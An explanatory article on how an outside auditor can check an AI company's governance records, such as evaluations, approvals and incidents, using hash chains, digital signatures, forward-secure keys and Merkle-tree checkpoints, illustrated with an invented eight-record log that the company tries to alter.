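# How an outside auditor can check an AI company's governance records without trusting the company

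## What the company claims and what the auditor must check

People outside a company that builds or runs AI systems may later need to establish which model was in service on a given day, how it did in safety tests, who approved its release, and what the company did when something went wrong. A governance record is a dated entry about one such matter, such as an evaluation result, an approval, a deployment or an incident. The company keeps these records in order in a log, which it presents to an outside auditor. It claims that the records are complete and that nobody has changed them.

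The auditor may be a regulator's inspector, a research institute or a firm hired by a customer, and has no particular reason to believe the company's claim. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. It also finds that developers tend to treat documentation as optional and a burden on their time, so gaps in a log do not necessarily mean that the company is hiding something.

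Computer scientists have developed ways to test much of such a claim, mostly for other kinds of log. They call a log tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect a change. A tamper-evident log can still contain false records, because a record that was false when it was written and never changed passes every test for changes.

### What governance records contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a list of events to log over a model's life. When a company picks a base model, it records the name, version and licence. When it fine-tunes the model, it records the dataset version and the approval to use it. When it evaluates the model, it records the results, what the testers covered and which limitations they knew of at sign-off. When it deploys the model, it records the approved version, the place, the time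 and the configuration. After an incident, it records when it noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided, such as a patch, a return to an older version or a suspension.

Software teams' tools already capture much of the technical record. Human decisions are more often recorded in emails and meeting notes, and Ojewale and colleagues want them in the same log as separate events. They define three types: approvals; risk waivers, which permit a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope; and attestations, which state, for example, that an evaluation was complete. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reasons, the model or deployment concerned, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

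In one invented case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the model answered, which instructions it was following, and who approved that deployment. A model card (the summary that developers publish alongside a model) is little help, because it describes the model at one release and the bank is asking about a particular day months later.

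### A log of eight records

An invented log, small enough to keep in one's head, will serve as the example from here on.

| Record | Date (2026) | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | The company registers a new model |
| 2 | 9 March | The model fails a safety evaluation |
| 3 | 16 March | Engineers add a mitigation |
| 4 | 20 March | A manager approves deployment |
| 5 | 24 March | The model passes a safety evaluation |
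| 6 | 26 March | The company deploys the model |
| 7 | 5 May | The model is involved in an incident |
| 8 | 6 May | The company suspends the model |

The manager approved deployment four days before the model first passed an evaluation, when the only evaluation on file was a failure. Nobody was very concerned about this until 5 May.

The company now wants to change the log and is considering four edits. It could change the failure in record 2 to a pass or to something vaguer. It could swap records 4 and 5 so that the evaluation seems to precede the approval, but it would also have to change the dates inside them, or 24 March would come before 20 March. It could delete record 7 and renumber record 8, which would leave a suspension with no visible cause. Or it could cut records 7 and 8 off the end of the log. This last edit, called truncation, is the neatest because the six remaining records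 are exactly the log an honest company would have shown a visitor in April.

All four edits replace an earlier version of the log, and anyone who kept a trace of that version can show the difference. Other kinds of deceit may leave no earlier version to find:

- **Backdating.** In May, after the incident, the company writes a risk assessment for the first time and dates it 18 March. If it also assembles the whole log in May, every record in it is the original. Only evidence about when the records came into existence can expose this.
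- **Never recording an event.** The incident happens and nobody writes record 7. The log has no gap in its numbering, because the company never assigned the number.
- **Recording a falsehood.** The model fails again on 24 March and an employee enters a pass the same afternoon. The record is punctual, and nobody alters it afterwards.

For an event that never entered the log, or a record that was false when written, the auditor needs facts from somewhere else.

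### Why the company's own files prove little about their past

Suppose the auditor asks for the evaluation behind record 2 and receives a PDF dated 9 March. The date came from a company computer's clock or from whoever typed it, so an employee could create the same file in October and date it 9 March. A row in the company's database is no more reliable, because an administrator with write access can change "failed" to "passed" and can also change the time recorded in the next column. Many databases keep a history of changes, but the company controls that history too.

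Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, sorts these weaknesses into five gaps. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. On his account:

- operators can change or delete the entries of an ordinary log without detection;
- nobody can independently verify the order of the entries;
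- nothing shows that no entry is missing between two others;
- one party, the operator, controls the whole log;
- outsiders cannot check the log's integrity without trusting that party.

An auditor who reads such a log therefore trusts that the logging software worked, that the operator made no later edits, that no entries are missing, and that the times are right. Kamimura adds that this trust is hardest to justify when the audited party gains from a flattering record, which is also when people most need the audit.

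His draft calls the third gap completeness and proposes hash-tree proofs as the remedy. Those proofs can reveal that an entry was removed from the log. The word is better used for the broader property that the company recorded every event it should have, which no proof computed from the log can establish. Records can also be incomplete for mundane reasons. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that programmers design ordinary log entries for colleagues who are tracing a fault, and that an entry appears only if the relevant code happens to emit one.

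### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data. SHA-256, the formula in the software of Ojewale and colleagues, turns a one-line record or a thousand-page report into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, and changing "failed" to "passed" will almost certainly change it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the formulas in common use in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly construct data to fit a given hash, or find two different messages with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible messages than hashes, but finding one would take more computation than anybody has.

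An auditor who received the report's 64-character hash in March can check the full report in October without having seen it before. If the hashes match, the report has not changed since March. But the check depends on where the auditor got the March hash. If the company keeps the hash beside the report in its own database, anyone who edits the report can also recompute the hash, so a match would not show that the report is unaltered.

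A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the private key produced this signature for exactly these data. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) says that signatures can be used to detect unauthorised changes and confirm who signed. More important for an audit, it also says that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, and that the signer cannot easily disown it.

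The signature does not prove when the record was signed or whether it is true. A company that regrets its March version of record 2 can still sign a new one in October with the same key. This is risky for the company, because an outsider who still has the March version can prove to a court that the company signed two contradictory statements, and the court does not have to trust him.

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length and latest hash at one moment, and it fits in a few lines of text. It can cover the whole log because each record contains the hash of the record before it (a hash chain), so a change to record 2 changes every later hash. A Merkle tree instead joins the hashes in pairs up to a single top hash, which also changes if any record changes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calls each checkpoint a commitment and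 describes it as a snapshot of the entire log up to that point. Other writers call it a signed tree head or register head.

Suppose that on 27 March the auditor receives a checkpoint, signed by the company, that gives the log's length as six records and includes their hash. In October the company presents its log with record 2 altered. The auditor recomputes the hash of the first six records and gets a different value, so something in those records has changed. The auditor cannot recover the original text from the checkpoint alone. The checkpoint also doesn't cover records 7 and 8, which were added later, so the company can still drop them without contradicting anything it signed in March.

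### Whom the auditor trusts

How much an auditor can establish depends on whom the auditor trusts. It is safest to start from the worst case, in which the company writes the log, holds the signing keys, and may have intended to deceive from the first day. The auditor still trusts standard cryptography, meaning that nobody can forge a signature without the private key or find two inputs with the same hash. The auditor also trusts some parties the company does not control, such as a service that timestamps hashes or another outsider who has kept old checkpoints.

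Older work on secure logs assumed that the logging machine was honest at first. Schneier and Kelsey protected the entries made by a machine before an attacker might later capture it. This suits a hacked server, but not a company whose managers wish that record 2 had never existed, because nobody has broken in and there may have been no honest period to protect. Crosby and Wallach therefore treated the logger as untrusted throughout. It is the log's only author, and it builds and signs the log, but it must keep proving to auditors that it is behaving correctly. At least one of those auditors must be incorruptible.

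An AI company is an even harder case than the one Crosby and Wallach consider. They still trust the clients, the people or programs that send events to the log, at the moment of sending, and they rely on the clients to pass the resulting checkpoints to the auditors. In the example, the clients are the company's own evaluation software and release manager. Nobody independent is present when a record enters the log, and no checkpoint reaches an outsider unless someone has arranged for it. Crosby and Wallach concede in their conference slides that their design cannot keep "junk" out of a log, and here the same company would both supply the junk and keep the log.

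An auditor can assume that a company may be dishonest without accusing it. A check that works against a dishonest company works equally well against one dishonest administrator in an honest company, and it lets an honest company show that it is honest. For such a check to work, the auditor must give no weight to evidence that the company could have fabricated alone. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the links between hashes to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying them does expose a change by an intruder who edits a single line. But *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar design for recording AI-assisted work, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could recompute the entire chain after a change. An AI company controls the storage for its own records, so it could alter the log and still pass this check.

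A log's design alone does not make it tamper-evident. Crosby and Wallach observe that if the logger knows nobody will ever examine a certain checkpoint, it can tamper with whatever that checkpoint covers without being detected.

### The order of the audit

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) arranges the checks in an order that an auditor can follow. It carries little authority because it is an Internet-Draft by one author, a consultant in Florida, and the IETF has not endorsed it. This first version is dated 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. Its "Standards Track" label is the status the author hopes it will reach. Two of the steps rely on his other drafts, and the IETF's document server holds at least one rival proposal for verifiable AI governance. The steps are still worth using because the underlying techniques do not depend on the draft; Reilly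 credits Certificate Transparency, the established system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

In the terms used above, with "register" read as log and "register head" as checkpoint, the six steps are:

1. **Signature.** Check the signature on the record against a key that belonged to the company at the time the record states.
2. **Chain.** Check that the record contains the correct hash of the record before it, and that the numbering has no gaps.
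3. **Inclusion.** Check that the record stands under a checkpoint that the auditor holds.
4. **Anchoring.** Check that an outside timestamping service has attested that checkpoint, or a later one that supersedes it, and that an independent archive has a copy.
5. **Opening.** Where the log shows only the hash of a confidential field, obtain the field's contents and recompute the hash.
6. **Current state.** Read forward through later records, since one of them may have superseded the record in question.

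The fifth step is needed because a company may not want every reader of record 2 to see which dangerous capability the evaluation tested. Under Reilly's scheme, the company publishes a hash of that field mixed with a random number, called the salt, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The auditor later receives the contents and the salt and repeats the calculation. The sixth step is needed because someone who reads only record 6 will wrongly believe that the model is still in service.

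The signature and chain checks use only the files that the company hands over, so a company that rewrites record 2, recomputes every later hash and signs everything again will pass both. The inclusion check can catch the change if the auditor holds a checkpoint from before the rewriting. Anchoring brings in other parties who can confirm when a checkpoint existed. Reilly forbids a verifier to call any record verified if the anchoring step could not be completed, because the dates would then rest on the company's word alone. He also requires a new checkpoint at least daily, and another immediately after any incident or suspension. In the example, the company would have to issue a checkpoint on 5 May with a signed count of seven records. If someone outside the company kept a copy, it would contradict a log later cut to six.

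"Registers cannot detect a determined liar," Reilly writes in the draft, but they can show who made a false statement and by what date. For example, all six steps may succeed on record 5, the falsified pass of 24 March. But if a former employee produces the real results a year later, the company cannot claim that it had reported a failure, or that the record was a draft somebody else wrote, because it signed a definite statement and outsiders can show by what date. This evidence is useful only once the real results surface. Reilly expects the most common failure in practice to be people reading a verified log as proof that a system is well governed, so he wants verification software to avoid words such as "compliant" and "safe".

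An auditor working under the worst-case assumption has to add two checks to the six. The first is to compare checkpoints with other outsiders, because a company could keep two flawless logs and show one to the regulator and the other to its customers. Crosby and Wallach therefore call for auditors to collect checkpoints from several sources and reconcile them. The second check is to compare the log with facts that the company did not record in it. Reilly recommends this elsewhere in the draft and suggests looking at payments to suppliers, the destinations of network traffic and the lists of applications that staff can sign in to, any of which might point to an AI system missing from the log.

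## Recomputing hashes and signatures in the company's log

The auditor first recomputes the log's hashes and verifies its signatures to check that the records are still consistent with each other. This requires only the company's files, its public key and an ordinary laptop. The check fails if somebody has edited one record without updating the rest to match. The company can update the rest, though, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

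### The export and its exact format

The auditor should ask for every record, starting with the first, because each hash in a chain depends on the one before it and a checker cannot skip any. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a chain of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event belongs to the log would take 40 million hashes on average. They conclude that hash chains suit only small logs, or auditors who receive every event anyway. A log of evaluations, approvals and incidents is small, so asking for all of it is reasonable.

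If some records contain secrets, the log can hold hashes in their place, as in Reilly's scheme. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that does this for the full contents of every record. The contents are stored elsewhere and can be encrypted. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that logs permission decisions for AI agents, uses a similar arrangement to erase old data. After the operator wipes the contents, the auditor can still verify the chain because it covers their hashes, but can no longer read what was wiped.

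Next, the auditor needs to know exactly which bytes the company hashed. Many programs store records as JSON, a text format made of named fields that can appear in any order. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that programs may also differ in how they write decimal numbers and accented letters. Two programs can therefore compute different hashes for the same record, even if neither has altered it. A published rule that permits only one way of writing each record prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a strict form of CBOR, a compact binary format, and a similar rule exists for JSON.

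The rule must also ensure that two different records never produce the same bytes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves several properties of a hashed and signed log under this assumption. This requirement is easy to get wrong. If a program writes two numbers with nothing between them, then 1 failure in 120 tests and 11 failures in 20 tests both become "1120". The company could later replace one with the other without changing the hash.

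The auditor also has to know which fields the hash covers, because the company can edit any other field without changing the hash. The set of hashed fields may change over the years. The documentation of *waxseal*, a logging library, describes a production system that began to hash additional fields without marking which version of the format each record used. All the older records then failed verification, although nobody had tampered with them. The auditor should therefore ask for the format used in each period, ideally in a description that somebody outside the company received at the time.

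### Where the public key comes from

The export will probably include a public key, but the auditor should not rely on it. Anyone who rewrote the log could have signed every record with a new private key and put the matching public key in the export, and all the signatures would be valid.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have each logging system publish its identity through a separate channel, such as a signed statement from the operator. The auditor of an AI company might find the key in a contract from March, in a regulator's file, or with a customer who received it at the time. If the company has changed keys since, the auditor also needs the old key and the date of the change.

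If the auditor gets the key for checking signatures from an independent source, an intruder can't substitute a different one, but the company can still change an old record and re-sign it with its own signing key.

### Running the chain on the eight records

Write *r*ᵢ for the contents of record *i* as bytes, including its number and date, and *h*ᵢ for its hash. The chain is then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ), with *h*₀ = 0.

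Each record in the example log consists of its contents, the hash of the previous record, and the company's signature on the record's own hash. Record 1 has no predecessor, so its "previous hash" is a row of zeros. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the second string of bytes directly follows the first.

For each record in turn, the auditor does the following:

1. Check that its number is one higher than the number before.
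2. Recompute its hash from its contents and the previous hash that it stores.
3. Check the signature on that hash with the public key.
4. Compare the hash with the one stored in the next record.

Here is the honest log, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Record | What it reports | Stored hash of previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model registered | 0000 | 7c1e |
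| 2 | Evaluation failed | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Mitigation added | b93a | 04f7 |
| 4 | Deployment approved | 04f7 | e25d |
| 5 | Evaluation passed | e25d | 61b8 |
| 6 | Model deployed | 61b8 | 9fa0 |
| 7 | Incident | 9fa0 | 3d46 |
| 8 | Model suspended | 3d46 | c872 |

Suppose the company changes the failure in record 2 to a pass. The auditor recomputes the record's hash and gets, say, 58d1, but record 3 still stores b93a. The signature on record 2 also fails, because the company signed b93a. Records 3 to 8 are still consistent with one another, so the auditor can trace the problem to record 2.

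**Swapping records 4 and 5** breaks three links. The passed evaluation now follows record 3, but it stores e25d, the hash of the approval, instead of record 3's hash, 04f7. The approval now follows the evaluation but still stores 04f7. Record 6 now follows the approval but stores the hash of the original evaluation record. The company also had to change the numbers and dates inside the two records it moved, so their signatures fail too.

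If the company deletes record 7, the suspension still stores the hash 3d46, but the record before it is now record 6, whose hash is 9fa0. The numbering also jumps from 6 to 8 unless the company renumbers the suspension as 7, in which case the signature on that record fails.

The verification software in *aiAuthZ* reports a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash and a wrong record hash as separate faults, which helps the auditor work out what somebody did to the log.

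Kao shows why even a clever editor can't find a different set of records that leads to the same final hash. If two different logs of the same length have the same final hash, tracing both backwards leads to a step where the hash formula produced the same output from two different inputs, and in practice nobody can find such a pair. His argument for logs of different lengths has a gap, because it pads the shorter log with copies of its last hash and then treats those copies as if the formula had produced them at each step. Numbering the records closes the gap. The last records of the two logs then have different numbers, so the formula received different inputs at the last step.

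Any change to the log would therefore change the final hash. But the auditor needs to know the correct final hash, and so far has only the one the company supplied.

### Truncation and the full rewrite

Suppose the company removes records 7 and 8. The remaining numbers run from 1 to 6, every link holds, and the signatures are the genuine ones from March, so all four steps succeed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes the audit log of a biosecurity screening system, explains that any chain cut short is still valid. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, consider truncation a realistic attack because an intruder wants to delete the latest entries, written just before the break-in. A company has much the same motive when its log ends with an embarrassing incident.

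Some designs end a log with a closing record, so that an auditor can tell when the end is missing. This works for the log of a finished task, but the governance log of a company still in business has no end, and so no closing record to look for. Even if the design required one, the company could sign a new closing record and place it after record 6.

A full rewrite takes slightly more work. The company changes record 2, computes the new hash and stores it in record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, so the company updates record 4, and so on to the end. It then signs the seven new hashes with its usual key. If the company only wants to delete the incident, it has to re-sign only the suspension, which is the last record.

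The resulting log is identical to the one the company would have had if the model had passed the evaluation on 9 March, so the auditor cannot detect the change from the export alone. The company can recompute even a long log quickly. In the tests of *AuditWeave*, recording an event took about 39 microseconds in a log of 100,000 events. At that speed, a company could recompute the whole chain in about four seconds, plus the time for signing.

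Kao's proof that his log detects tampering doesn't cover tampering by the company, because it assumes the attacker lacks the private key, which the company has. The attacker in the proof knows the public key and may request valid entries for any events he likes. He wins if he produces a valid entry for an event he never submitted. Kao shows that to do this, the attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature. The theorem is correct, but an auditor who reads "provably tamper-evident" in a company's documentation should check which attackers the proof covers.

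*BioFirewall* reports the same limit in its own software, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. If that administrator shortened or rewrote the log, an auditor could detect the change only by comparing the log with an earlier hash and record count from another source.

### Shared secrets in place of signatures

Some logs protect their records with an HMAC instead of a signature. An HMAC is a short code computed from the data and a secret key. It protects against an intruder who can write to the database but does not have the key, because the intruder cannot compute the right code for an altered record.

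Anyone who checks an HMAC needs the key that made it, and can use that key to make new ones. Suppose the auditor kept a copy of record 2 from March that reports a failure and has a valid HMAC. In October the company presents a version that reports a pass, also with a valid HMAC. The auditor takes both to court, and the company replies that the auditor had the key too and could have made up the failure. The court cannot tell from the HMACs which version is genuine. With public-key signatures, the company could not give this reply, because the auditor could not have signed the March copy.

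Without the key the auditor is no better off, because he then has to ask the company whether the codes are correct.

The word "signed" does not always mean that a log uses public-key signatures. The description of *auditchain*, a Python library for audit logs, says that records are "signed" when the user supplies a key, but the method is HMAC-SHA256, which uses the same key to create and check a signature. An auditor who hears that a log is signed should ask whether he can check the signatures with a key that could not have produced them.

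*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it, which makes public checking possible. Ma and Tsudik similarly distinguish between logs that only a small private group can verify and logs that anybody can. An outside auditor whose findings have to convince others should want a log that anybody can verify.

### Keys that change after every entry

A thief who steals a company's signing key can re-sign old records as well as write new ones. In 1997 Bellare and Yee proposed a defence they called forward integrity. The logging machine regularly changes its key and erases the old one, so a thief who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier entries.

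Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, developed the idea with a hash chain. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. At the start the logging machine shares a secret key, *A*₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it adds the entry to the chain and uses the current key *A*ⱼ to compute a code, much like an HMAC, over the latest hash. It then computes the next key as

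*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

and erases *A*ⱼ. (The full version hashes a fixed label along with the key.) Nobody can run the hash formula backwards, so a thief who finds *A*₇ can compute *A*₈ but not *A*₆. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute all the keys and check every code.

In the example, an intruder who breaks in on 1 April finds the key for record 7 but cannot make a valid code for an altered record 2. He can write whatever he likes from then on, and Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries made after an attacker has taken control of the machine.

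Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in the scheme. One is truncation, since the trusted machine may have no record of how many entries there should be. The other comes from a shortcut that Schneier and Kelsey allow, in which a checker verifies only the last code because the hash beneath it covers all earlier entries. But the intruder has the current key, so he can alter record 2, recompute all the hashes after it, and attach valid codes from record 7 onwards. The last code is then correct, even though those on records 2 to 6 are wrong. To detect this, an auditor of a log with changing keys has to check every code.

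Ma and Tsudik's solution merges all the codes or signatures into one as the log grows and discards the individual ones. An intruder who breaks in later cannot remove the last few entries from the merged value, because he would need the discarded ones to do it.

All of these schemes depend on the logging machine erasing what it is supposed to erase, at least until the break-in, but no outsider can confirm that every copy of a secret is gone. A company that intended to deceive could have copied *A*₀ on 2 March, then used it in October to recompute every key and rewrite the log from the first record, with codes that the trusted machine would accept. It could also have kept the pieces that Ma and Tsudik's scheme is supposed to discard.

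Schneier and Kelsey say their scheme could be used on a computer whose user wants to "rewrite history." That can work if the user cannot get at the machine's secrets, as with a sealed smart card, but an AI company runs its own servers and can get at the secrets on them. Changing the keys over time still helps, for instance against an employee who gains access in May and wants to alter the log entries from March.

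### What AuditWeave tested

Vimal Nakrani, an independent researcher, used his Python library, AuditWeave, to test how well a plain chain catches ordinary tampering. In each randomised trial, a test program built a fresh log, then edited a field, swapped two events, deleted an event or inserted a forged one. The library's verification flagged the altered log in all 2,000 trials, 500 for each kind of change.

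Insertion is the subtlest of the four. The forger can give the new event the correct hash of the event before it, so that link is valid. But the genuine event that follows still stores the hash of the event that originally preceded it, and every later number is off by one.

A company can hardly object that a hash chain would slow its systems down. Over 10,000 events, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, about 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add a plain entry to a list. But Nakrani points out that a single call to an AI model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Verifying a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds on one processor core.

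Nakrani himself says that the perfect score follows from the way a chain works. The experiment shows that his code does what the design requires, which is worth knowing, but it was never likely to reveal a weakness in the design. Several things that matter to an outside auditor remained untested:

- **An operator who recomputes the chain.** No trial included one, and verification would have passed the result.
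- **Deletion at the end.** He does not report it separately. Deleting the last event leaves a valid chain, so the 500 deletions that verification caught were presumably all further up.
- **Signatures.** The events had none. *AuditWeave*'s project page, for version 0.1.0, still lists signed attestations as a future feature.
- **False entries.** The design assumes that the software records events honestly in the first place.

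Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a harder test that included the end of the log. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the very end. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed them at the final event, which has no successor to store its hash. They also tried forks, in which a second history branches off from the original, much as a rewritten log does. The chain caught none of these, because each branch is internally consistent. They detected every fork only when they compared the branches with hashes that the system had earlier published on a blockchain. These were single runs on synthetic data, but they match what the formula predicts, and together with Nakrani's result they give a fairly good picture of what a chain can do by itself.

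### Verification software from outside the company

An auditor will want a program to do all this, and the company may offer its own. In *aiAuthZ*, for example, the server that keeps the log can also recompute the chain on request and report the first break. This is useful to the operator's staff, but an outside auditor who relied on it would be trusting the company's server, which a dishonest company could program to report a pass every time.

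Software written in good faith can also give the auditor a wrong result. If the same programmer wrote the code that creates records and the code that checks them, both may contain the same mistake. For example, if both leave the date out of the hash, the company could change the approval date in record 4 to 25 March, after the passed evaluation, and the checking program would not detect the change.

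*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website by the developer of the logging tool Vaara, proposes a stricter standard. The verifier should share no code with the program that made the records, and should reproduce the same bytes from the published format. (Article 12 of the EU's AI Act covers record-keeping for high-risk systems.) The developer supplies such a verifier as a single file that depends on two public libraries. It still comes from the maker of the logging tool, so a cautious auditor would write another one. This takes little work once the format is public, because the chain formula is one line and good signature libraries are free.

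The post also recommends that a verifier treat any gap, broken signature or reordered step as a failure, not a warning, because a tired reader will scroll past warnings. Bindschaedler and colleagues' verifier can return "incomplete" as well as "verified" and "tampered". The "incomplete" result would help an auditor, who would need to ask the company different questions about a missing file than about an altered one.

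Before relying on any verifier, the auditor can test it on damaged copies of the export, as Nakrani did with his own logs. It should reject a copy if record 2 has been altered, records 4 and 5 have been swapped, or record 7 has been removed. Even a correct verifier will accept a copy that stops after record 6, because nothing in that copy shows that there were originally eight records.

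## Comparing the log with checkpoints taken earlier

An auditor who holds a checkpoint signed when the log had eight records will see that a six-record log is too short, but the auditor in the running example holds only the 27 March checkpoint, signed when the log had six.

An auditor with the complete export needs only a hash chain to test the first six records against that checkpoint. But some outsiders should not see every record. A customer may be entitled to see only one evaluation, and an outside organisation may want to follow the log without reading its records. Some logs are also too long to send. A Merkle tree lets the company prove facts about the log with a few hashes, without sending the whole log.

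### The tree over the eight records

Ralph Merkle described hash trees in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Thirty years later, Crosby and Wallach showed how to use one to prove that a growing log still contains all its earlier entries, unchanged. Certificate Transparency adopted nearly the same tree. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies its second version, gives the exact rules used in the example here.

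The company first hashes the contents *r*ᵢ of each record separately, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs until one is left:

- hash of a record: *ℓ*ᵢ = H(0 ‖ *r*ᵢ)
- hash of two joined hashes: H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and the 1 are single bytes that distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, a log of four "records", each made by joining two hashes, would have the same top hash as the genuine log of eight.

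```
                  T8
          ┌───────┴───────┐
          A               D
      ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
     1–2     3–4      B       C
    ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

A is the hash of the group 1–4, B of the pair 5–6, C of the pair 7–8, and D of the group 5–8. The top hash is therefore

T₈ = H(1 ‖ A ‖ H(1 ‖ B ‖ C)).

When the number of records is not a power of two, the rule splits the list at the largest power of two below that number. Six records split into four and two, so the top hash in March was

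T₆ = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B).

A and B appear in both formulas. Once a group of two, four or eight records is full, its hash never changes, however long the log becomes. Cox (2019) calls such hashes permanent in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, and the proofs below depend on them.

### Proving that record 7 is in the log

Suppose a customer holds a checkpoint for length eight, containing T₈, and the company shows the customer only the incident report, record 7. To prove that the report comes from the log, the company adds three hashes: *ℓ*₈, B and A. This list is the inclusion proof. The customer then does the following:

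1. Hash record 7 to get *ℓ*₇.
2. Join *ℓ*₇ and *ℓ*₈ to get C.
3. Join B and C to get D.
4. Join A and D, and compare the result with T₈.

If the two values match, record 7 was in the log when the company signed the checkpoint. A different report would pass only if the company had found two inputs with the same hash. The proof also fixes the record's position, because the number 7 determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. The customer can check all this without seeing any of the other seven records.

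transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents Google's open-source log software Trillian, stresses that readers have to do this calculation for every record they use. An operator can alter a stored record and leave all the hashes as they were, and somebody who merely downloads the record will not notice.

### Proving that eight records extend the first six

The auditor with the March checkpoint has a different question. The company has now signed a new checkpoint containing T₈, and the auditor wants to know whether it continues the log behind T₆. The company answers with a consistency proof, which here consists of A, B and C. The auditor makes two calculations:

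- H(1 ‖ A ‖ B) should equal the T₆ signed in March.
- H(1 ‖ A ‖ H(1 ‖ B ‖ C)) should equal the T₈ signed in October.

Both calculations use the same A and B. If both results are right, the first six records covered by the October checkpoint are identical to the six covered by the March one, and in the same order. With SHA-256, the whole proof takes 96 bytes and contains no records.

If the company changes the failure in record 2 to a pass and rebuilds the tree, the group 1–4 gets a new hash, A′, and the new top hash depends on A′. The company must supply the old A to pass the first calculation and A′ to pass the second. No single value passes both, so the company cannot produce a valid proof, even though the altered log is internally consistent.

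The failed proof doesn't identify the changed record, so the auditor can ask for an inclusion proof of each of the six records under the *March* checkpoint. A company that kept the old hashes can still prove all of them except the new record 2.

Record 4 belongs to the first group and record 5 to the next pair, so swapping them changes both A and B, and the consistency proof fails again.

The March checkpoint doesn't cover the incident, so the company can still delete records 7 and 8, or only record 7. If it deletes only record 7, the log consists of the six old records followed by a suspension, which is a valid extension of the March log.

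The outcome depends on which checkpoint the auditor holds:

| Edit made after 6 May | Checkpoint at length 6 | Checkpoint at length 7 | Checkpoint at length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change record 2 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Swap records 4 and 5 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Delete record 7, renumber record 8 | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Cut records 7 and 8 | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
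| Cut record 8 only | Missed | Missed | Exposed |

A comparison generally covers the records up to the last checkpoint the auditor holds. The company can still rewrite any later records.

A checkpoint also can't reveal edits made before the company signed it, because it fixes the records as they stood at that point. If the company had changed record 2 on 12 March, the checkpoint of 27 March would cover the altered version, and later proofs would show only that this version hadn't changed since. Nor would checkpoints reveal that the company had invented the whole log in one afternoon before issuing the first one. An auditor who receives a first checkpoint in October can use it to detect only changes made after the company signed it.

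### Crosby and Wallach's two kinds of audit

Crosby and Wallach built their model of an untrusted logger around these two proofs. They call asking for an inclusion proof "membership auditing" and asking for a consistency proof "incremental auditing."

An auditor needs both incremental and membership audits. An incremental audit checks a consistency proof, which contains only hashes, so a company that had lost record 2, or didn't want to show it, could keep passing these audits forever. A membership audit makes the company produce the record, but on its own it shows only that the record belongs to *some* log that the company once signed.

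For this reason the model treats every checkpoint, to begin with, as the summary of a separate history. A dishonest logger may have signed snapshots that disagree about the past, and nothing in a single snapshot would reveal it. The requirement that rules this out is called historical consistency. Take a position *i* and two checkpoints at lengths *j* and *k*, with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *k*, and suppose that three proofs are valid:

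- a consistency proof from checkpoint *j* to checkpoint *k*;
- an inclusion proof that record X stands at position *i* under checkpoint *j*;
- an inclusion proof that record Y stands at position *i* under checkpoint *k*.

Then X and Y must be the same record.

In the example, the company might prove to a customer in March that record 2 is a failure and to a regulator in October that it is a pass. Each inclusion proof could be valid under its own checkpoint. But the company could not prove that the October checkpoint extends the March one, and anyone who held both and asked for that proof would find this out.

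Crosby and Wallach are chiefly concerned with rollback attacks, in which the logger returns to an earlier length and adds different records from there, forking the history and abandoning the old branch. On 7 May the company could roll back to length six and add a new record 7 in which it reports having taken the model out of service for maintenance. The new branch would agree with every checkpoint up to length six, so only the checkpoints of 5 and 6 May, which belong to the abandoned branch, would contradict it.

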